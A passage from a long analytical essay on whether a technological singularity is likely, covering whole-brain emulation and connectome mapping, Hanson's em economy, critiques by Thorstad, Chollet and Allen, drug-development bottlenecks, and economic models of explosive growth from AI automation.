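Chalmers pointed out that copying alone doesn't make anyone cleverer, so emulation's feedback loop has to run through hardware or software, with emulated engineers designing better chips or finding ways to run on less computing power. The software gains could be surprisingly large. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because nobody will know at first what can safely be left out. If the first one ran at level 5 and its copies discovered that level 4 was enough, the same chips could run 10,000 times as many of them. This one-time gain would equal more than thirteen doublings.

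### Hanson's emulation economy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world run by emulations, or "ems". Most of his ems are copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. A typical em thinks roughly a thousand times as fast as a human, and competition between copies pushes wages down to about the cost of the hardware needed to run an em. Hanson expects this economy to double about once a month.

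One of his reasons is that labour now limits growth. A country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers soon runs out of people to operate them, and new workers take about twenty years to raise. If factories could make the computers that ems run on, they could produce workers as quickly as other goods. Growth would then depend on how fast factories could reproduce everything in the economy, including themselves.

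The other reason is based on his history of growth, described earlier. The economy's doubling time fell about 250-fold when farming replaced hunting and about 150-fold when industry replaced farming. If the economy now doubles every fifteen years, another fall of that size would cut the doubling time to between three and six weeks.

The argument about labour is better than the one from history because it explains why growth would speed up. The historical argument rests on two jumps and gives no reason to expect a third of the same size. But the labour argument alone doesn't show that the economy would double every month. Davidson and Hadshar estimated a doubling time of about a year for robots, and even that looked fast for chip factories. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with twofold for one that doubles every year.

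Running an em at a thousand times human speed also raises an engineering problem. A level 4 model updates a thousand times for each second of the brain's own time, so at that speed each update would have to finish in a millionth of a second. Tens of thousands of chips would have to exchange signals in that time. Light travels only 300 metres in a millionth of a second, which rules out spreading one em across a large data centre.

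### From the worm to the mouse

A *connectome* is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The last column applies the lower figure to every animal.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map that shows synapses | Whole nervous system or brain at $100 a neuron |
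|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Everything (1986), with about ten more maps since | $30,000 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, but corrections unfinished in 2025 | $10 million |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain (2024); brain and nerve cord (2025) | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain (2025) | $7 billion |
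| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain (2024) | $8.6 trillion |

The human figure is probably too low, because mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish larva's. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. That cost has halved roughly every five years since 1986, and at that pace it would take about 70 more years to reach one cent.

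Even the maps of small pieces of mammal brain are unfinished. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse and then scanned the same cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. Software found 523 million synapses among the roughly 120,000 neurons there. By January 2025, people had corrected the software's tracings of just over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry the neurons' signals. In the human sample, they had fully corrected the tracings of 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

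A newer American project aims to scan up to ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. That makes one cubic millimetre per microscope per year. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 450 microscope-years and a human brain more than a million. The project has to develop its methods as well as use them, so later projects should go faster.

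AI is already speeding up this work. In 2018, researchers needed about 11 hours to trace one fly neuron. For the later map of the complete fly brain, software did most of the tracing, and people spent about 19 minutes on each neuron. At that rate, a human brain would still take more than 13 million years of full-time work, so mapping one is possible only if AI does nearly all of it.

Researchers can image brain tissue with ordinary light microscopes as well as electron microscopes. In *expansion microscopy*, they infuse the tissue with a gel and make it swell until details as small as synapses become visible. They can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. The research organisation E11 Bio gives neurons different combinations of 18 proteins, like barcodes, so that software can recognise two separated pieces of the same cell. This made automatic tracing eight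 times as accurate as with a single colour.

### What the digital worm and fly can do

Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for forty years, but they still can't reproduce its full behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, can follow a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag. It contains 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its makers adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the activity looked right, because nobody had measured the real strengths.

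Attempts to model the fly's brain have gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the new fly connectome into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They used the simplest kind of spiking neuron and set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in it. They had to fit only one number, an overall strength for all synapses, which they chose so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make it extend its feeding tube. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent matched experiments on real flies. So a wiring diagram contains a lot of information about how a brain works, at least for reflexes like these. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, acknowledge that the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and that it lacks the direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the brain's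 chemical signals.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu is the senior scientist, announced the world's first upload of a brain that produces several behaviours. Okezone's *Ilmuwan Sukses Ciptakan Replika Otak Digital Pertama di Dunia* (2026) quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as insisting that this was a copy of a biological brain, not an animation. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks, cleans itself and feeds.

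Eon connected Shiu's published brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body, as Habertürk's *Meyve sineğinin beyni sanal ortamda canlandı! Dünyanın ilk tam beyin emülasyonu* explains. Only the connection was new, and Eon hadn't released the code for it when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. The connection matters because Shiu's model covers only the brain. The circuits that move a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, which has another 33,000 or so neurons, so some other program must have turned the brain's output into steps. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi* reports that the neuroscientist Dan Turner-Evans and colleagues also objected to the talk of uploading because, in their view, Eon had run a static map with a physics program and had not transferred any living fly's personality or thoughts.

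By September a YouTuber had put a digital copy of a fly's brain into the video game Minecraft, according to IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026). Eon plans to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, which would take 500 times as many neurons as the fly's. Nobody has mapped even one per cent of a mouse's brain in the necessary detail.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

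*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes scanning a brain from knowing the rules by which its neurons compute and change. Without those rules, even a perfect scan could not be run on a computer, just as you could not run an artificial neural network if you knew every connection but not what each unit does with its inputs.

A wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans doesn't capture all the signals between its neurons. In 2023 researchers activated the neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them.

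Recording the brain's activity can supply some of what the scan lacks, but it gets harder as brains get bigger. Scientists can record about half of a worm's neurons at once, about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's and about 1 per cent of a mouse's. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Models with quite different synapses can also produce the same activity, so a recording may not show which model is right. One team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The results suggested that predicting two minutes of activity would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

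Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the rules in small animals, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then use them to infer how a mammal's neurons behave from their shape and proteins. The plan is sensible, and the fly model's 91 per cent result gives it some support. But the synapses in that model never change. An emulated researcher would be useless if it couldn't form new memories, so an emulation would also have to copy the rules of learning, which are among the hardest things to infer from dead tissue.

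### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

Part of the knowledge needed to emulate a brain might be very useful to AI developers, even though a partial emulation could not do research. They could use a discovery about how neurons learn, for example, long before anyone had scanned a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom listed such spin-offs among the benefits of their plan and warned that AI might overtake it.

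As of 2026, human-level AI seems far more likely to arrive before brain emulation than after it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A single large chip company employs tens of thousands. AI has also advanced without copying the brain in any detail. People in the field have noticed, and Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a talk called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines".

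If AI comes first, emulation might follow quickly, since capable AI could trace neurons, design microscopes and search for the missing rules. But emulation would then be a product of the software route and could no longer start the Singularity.

### Would emulation first be safer?

Some advocates want brain emulation to come before AI. They argue that an emulated person would have human feelings and loyalties, which people have thousands of years of experience in judging, while an AI might have goals that nobody can recognise or predict. Emulated researchers running at high speed could also work for centuries of their own time on making AI safe before anyone built it. Emulation would probably give more warning too, since nobody could scan a human brain without first working on mouse brains for years.

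Bostrom discusses this in *Superintelligence* and is not persuaded. He thinks brain-inspired AI could be more dangerous than other kinds if it came first, because its makers would have borrowed mechanisms they only partly understood. Emulations would probably go on to build advanced AI, so the world would face two dangerous transitions. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that emulation carries a 5 per cent risk of its own. If emulated researchers then cut the risk from AI to 12 per cent, the total falls to about 16 per cent, and developing emulation first is safer. If they cut it only to 17 per cent, the total rises to about 21 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that emulations would have to make AI a good deal safer just to offset their own risk.

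Emulations would not necessarily be safe, either. The first ones might be faulty copies with damaged judgement, and a person who can be copied and edited may not stay recognisably human for long. Carl Shulman pointed out in a 2010 paper that copies of one loyal person could cooperate far more closely than ordinary people do. A government or company with a million of them could become extremely powerful.

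The argument for emulation first also depends on someone holding AI back until emulation is ready, which could take several decades. For comparison, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after each new model.

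## Would greater intelligence from any route transform the world quickly?

Some objections to the Singularity apply whichever route supplies the extra intelligence. For example, an AI chemist, an emulated one and a genetically enhanced one would all have to wait for the same reaction to finish. These objections are easier to judge if we separate three things that could grow explosively. Capability is what minds can do, technology is the stock of working drugs, machines and methods, and output is what the economy produces in a year. An AI could solve every open problem in mathematics while hospitals used the same drugs as before and the economy grew by 2 per cent.

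Capability may not rise evenly across fields. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

### Who has to prove what

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He attacks what is supposed to happen next:

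1. The hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow faster and faster until it is many times greater than ours.
2. Very few things grow like that for long, so the claim starts out improbable and needs strong evidence.
3. There are general reasons to expect a slowdown. Ideas get harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and resources and physical laws set limits. Intelligence also seems to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it.
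4. Chalmers and Bostrom, the hypothesis's leading philosophical defenders, don't provide evidence of the necessary strength.
5. So nobody should be confident in it at present.

This argument depends mostly on step 4, which is convincing against Chalmers, but it doesn't rule out a Singularity. To support his claim that better designers make much better machines, Chalmers cited Alan Turing, who designed a computer when most people couldn't have designed anything like it. Thorstad replies that a success from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, can't show that the hundredth round of improvement will go as well.

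In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. He supposes that systems double in ability every 18 months while people's effort stays constant, so recalcitrance halves with each doubling. If the system then takes over its own design, effort rises with its ability, the growth exponent p becomes 2, and ability goes to infinity after 18 months.

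Thorstad objects that effort on chips wasn't constant, citing the 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law, and concludes that the record wouldn't support even exponential growth. That conclusion is too strong for chips. By the calculation given earlier, each doubling of transistor density took about 15 per cent more research than the last but added twice as many transistors, so the research needed for each added transistor fell by more than 40 per cent per doubling. This is close to the 50 per cent that Bostrom assumed, and using the corrected figure in his model lowers p only from 2 to about 1.8.

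Thorstad's better objection is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The number on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

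Protein folding has since become a poor example, because DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a huge jump in 2020, largely through a better method. More importantly, the feedback loop depends on how much useful research gets done, not on intelligence as such, and a thousand good AI researchers can do far more than one without being any more intelligent. Estimates of r try to measure this directly, and they leave open whether Thorstad is right.

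In *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad, Tom Davidson and a co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They think the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In the discussion of their paper, a critic objected that identical copies of an AI don't bring new ideas and training the way newly hired researchers do. The co-author answered that a company that keeps hiring from a limited pool has to accept worse and worse engineers.

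Thorstad rejected the retreat to a weak version in an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He says this version drops both the acceleration and the vast superiority to humans, which makes it "an entirely different claim". He is right that it can't rescue the original claim. But a government preparing for the next ten years needs to know whether AI will change quickly, even if the change falls short of his definition. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly bring dangerous changes in a short time.

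### Minds and their surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet questioned whether a better mind would achieve much by itself. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's own summary of his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture.
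2. Most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation.
3. At present our environment limits what we can achieve, and our brains don't.
4. So improving the brain, or building a better artificial one, wouldn't set off an explosion.

Chollet also argued from history that science advances at a steady pace, even though it already improves the tools scientists use and receives more people and money every decade. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected intelligence to rise linearly too.

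Chollet mocked the idea that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural power over the environment. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that a human would seem to have such power to a chimpanzee, and that people in 1517 might have called the civilisation of 2017 magic.

These two comparisons support different sides. Humans and chimpanzees live on the same planet, so the difference in what they have done to it must come largely from their brains. But people in 1517 had the same brains as we do. They lacked the knowledge and equipment accumulated over the next five centuries, which is what Chollet thought mattered.

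Yudkowsky also mentioned how quickly programs had improved at Go. That example shows where Chollet's third premise fails. A Go program's environment is a set of rules, so it can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately. Mathematics and much of programming are similar. In medicine or engineering, the environment takes weeks or years to respond, and the premise is much more plausible.

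Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats brute-force search on randomly chosen problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see anyone draw useful conclusions from it. Real problems aren't random, since proteins, languages and computer programs all contain regularities that a mind can exploit.

The prediction of linear progress has fit AI itself poorly. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures that Epoch AI tested in April 2026. But AI companies were also spending far more each year, so this doesn't refute Chollet's claim that science needs growing resources to keep up its pace. His argument about the environment doesn't depend on the prediction.

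### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had raised a different difficulty in 2011, in an essay disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045. Their argument, as summarized in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, is that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, and Allen and Greaves expected the opposite. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation. They called this growing difficulty the complexity brake.

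Kurzweil's reply began with a complaint, reprinted in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), that Allen cited only a 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Another part, in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), uses an analogy with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole follows precise laws. Kurzweil argued that single inventions are similarly unpredictable, while the overall trend is smooth. He also accused Allen of mistaking the end of one technology for the end of the trend.

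The analogy holds for random setbacks, which tend to cancel out across many projects. But an obstacle that made every project harder would slow the whole trend, as a gas cools when all its molecules lose energy.

Cannon (2011) made a better reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that with good enough scanning, people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Brain emulation hasn't yet proved him right, even for the worm *C. elegans*, but AI has come much closer. Developers now train language models without understanding the brain or fully understanding the models themselves. This is the third of Allen and Greaves's options, and it needed far less brain science than they or Kurzweil expected.

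The examples of AI's narrowness in "The Singularity Isn't Near" are out of date too. The article said that a chess program couldn't apply its skill to other games, and that medical programs couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one method, although it trained separately for each. Today's language models easily answer questions like the one about the tightrope walker. The complexity brake still matters where progress requires understanding, including in the genetics of intelligence and most of medicine.

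### Two days of design and eleven months of waiting

In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. The design drew on years of earlier research, but once Moderna had the design, more intelligence could have saved little time. In the main trial, about 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers then had to wait for some of them to fall ill. The result rested on 196 cases, of which 185 were in the placebo group.

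Eleven months was also exceptionally fast. Companies made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, regulators examined results as they came in, and the virus was spreading so quickly that the cases soon added up. For an ordinary drug, suppose the work takes twelve years, in round numbers:

| Step | People only | Instant thinking | Instant thinking and shorter trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 4 years | 1 year (laboratory tests) | 1 year |
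| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Human trials, while factories prepare | 6 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Regulators' review | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total | 12 years | 9 years | 6 years |

A mind that thought infinitely fast would deliver the drug only a third faster. It could save more time by finding an early sign in patients' blood that reliably predicts who will recover, because trials could then stop sooner. But researchers would first have to follow patients for years to check that the sign is reliable. A very good computer model of the body might replace some trials, but it would need a lot of experimental data, and regulators would need reasons to trust it.

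Greater intelligence could increase the number of new drugs more than it speeds up the development of each one. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI chose candidates so well that five in ten succeeded, the same hospitals and volunteers would yield five times as many drugs. Patients would see no difference for years, and then medicine would improve much faster than it does now. That would be an enormous benefit, but it wouldn't be runaway growth, because a process that waits years for each result can't compound often. Ord points out that frequent compounding matters even more for faster-than-exponential growth than for ordinary growth.

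Thorstad uses drugs as evidence that ideas get harder to find. Regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number halved about every nine years. But Jack Scannell and colleagues, who published the figures in 2012, also blamed more cautious regulators and the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs. The decline therefore reflects the rising cost of proving that a drug is worth having as well as the difficulty of thinking of one, and extra intelligence would help much less with the proof.

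### Ten million times as much research

Medicine is an unusually slow case because it needs clinical trials, which software does not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines how much technology as a whole would speed up if AI multiplied the world's research effort. Economists track technological progress through productivity, which is how much an economy produces with the same workers and machines. Productivity grows by about 1.5 per cent a year, while research effort has grown by about 4 per cent.

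If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.75, those rates imply that β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is 2. Making technology advance ten times as fast would then take about 22 times as much research at the start. After a decade, keeping up that pace would take nearly 1,200 times as much, because the remaining ideas would be much harder to find. An AI workforce of the size that Chan and colleagues describe might supply that much research.

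Growth would speed up less if each tenfold increase in research effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. On that assumption, ten million times as much research raises productivity growth to 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times today's rate, even if ideas never get harder to find. If they do get harder to find, it is unclear whether technology would speed up even tenfold. Past data can't show which formula is right, because nobody has ever multiplied research effort by anything like ten million.

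### Looking for the Singularity in economic statistics

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an explosion in output in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). In his growth model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If it replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1), cheaper computing takes over more and more of production, and growth speeds up. *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) notes that the theory needs a large elasticity. If σ is below 1, computing just becomes a cheap input, and growth depends on whatever is still scarce.

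Nordhaus derived tests from the model. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, there are six, including these two:

- Productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches. It was slowing down.
- The share of income that goes to the owners of capital should approach 100 per cent, because machines would be doing nearly all the work. In standard models of today's economy it is around 30 per cent.

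He concluded that the Singularity was not near, which the summary takes to mean not before 2100. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that he didn't distinguish singular growth from growth that merely keeps accelerating. The omission makes little difference, since the tests would have detected either.

A bigger problem is that the tests can detect a change only after it has spread through the economy. If a company finished an AI in 2030 that could do all office work, the productivity figures for 2029 would look ordinary. Nordhaus's data also predate today's language models. They are good evidence that personal computers and the internet weren't setting off an explosion, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do research.

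Newer scepticism among economists has a similar limit. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a small effect and has warned against hype. But *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and doubted anyone could forecast AI's longer-term effect on research. His estimate therefore doesn't rule out a later explosion.

### The work that machines leave behind

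If an economy needs every kind of work, the tasks that machines can't do will eventually determine how fast it grows. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) makes this argument by applying to AI the economist William Baumol's explanation of why concerts get more expensive as other work becomes more productive. Baumol's example was the string quartet, which takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Haydn's day.

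Suppose people want all goods in fixed proportions, and each year machines take over 2 per cent of the work that people still do. The same workers then have slightly fewer tasks to cover each year, so output grows by about 2 per cent. After 114 years machines would do 90 per cent of the original work, and growth would still be 2 per cent. The example helps explain how two centuries of automation could pass without growth rates exploding.

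But in the same example, if machines took over half of the remaining work each year, output would double each year, and once they could do everything, people would no longer limit it. Aghion and his colleagues found that automating all research could produce a singularity under some conditions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a similar constraint within AI research. In its model, research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates, the rate at which effective compute grows and the rate at which the limit set by human-only work rises as that work shrinks.

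So the argument is a reason to expect slow growth only if people keep doing some important work for a long time. They might, because laws require a human judge or patients insist on a human nurse. The drug trial is a harder case, because replacing the doctors wouldn't remove a delay caused by the patients' own biology.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which inflation-adjusted world output is more than 30 per cent above its previous peak, a comparison that excludes quick recoveries from disasters. They give three reasons why AI that can replace workers might cause such growth.

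One reason is that AI workers, unlike people, can be built with the money that the economy earns. Doubling all the workers and machines should about double output, since one could build a second copy of everything. Doubling research spending also improves technology, eventually by about 25 per cent if r is about 0.32, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy. Doubling all inputs, including research, therefore multiplies output by about 2.5, which pays for a larger expansion next time. Growth would keep accelerating even if doubling the workers and machines raised output by only a little more than 60 per cent. An explosion in the whole economy is therefore possible with r far below 1, while a loop that relies on research alone needs an r above 1.

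Another reason doesn't need better technology at all:

1. In 2023 a dollar bought about 2 × 10^18 operations a year of computing.
2. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second for a brain comes to about 3 × 10^22 a year.
3. If software were as efficient as the brain, an AI worker would therefore cost about $15,000 to build.
4. At that price, output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if the economy invested at least a fifth of its income, about what Western countries have historically saved.

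Erdil and Besiroglu found that investment delays of a few years lowered the growth rate only slightly. The result is much more sensitive to the cost of each AI worker. If an AI needed ten times as much computing as a brain, the economy would have to invest all its income, leaving people nothing to live on. Cheaper chips or more efficient software would relax this requirement.

Their remaining reason is that rapid automation over a few years could raise output sharply, perhaps only for a while.

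They consider nine objections, including regulation, limited land and energy, problems in making AI do what people want, slow automation, and customers who prefer things made by humans. They criticize many of these objections for lacking numbers. Land and energy must eventually limit growth, for example, but critics seldom calculate whether that would happen before growth had sped up tenfold. They take regulation more seriously, although stopping growth that way would probably require most of the world to cooperate for a long time. They also admit that they apply their models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

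The AI in the second calculation is no more productive than an average American worker. Output could therefore explode without an explosion in AI capability, if companies could build huge numbers of these AI workers cheaply. Output might also grow slowly for years even after someone built an AI far more intelligent than any human, if it ran on a few expensive computers or the law kept it out of most jobs.

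Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two estimates are compatible because the survey asked about a period of only two years, which is less time than chipmakers usually need to build a factory.
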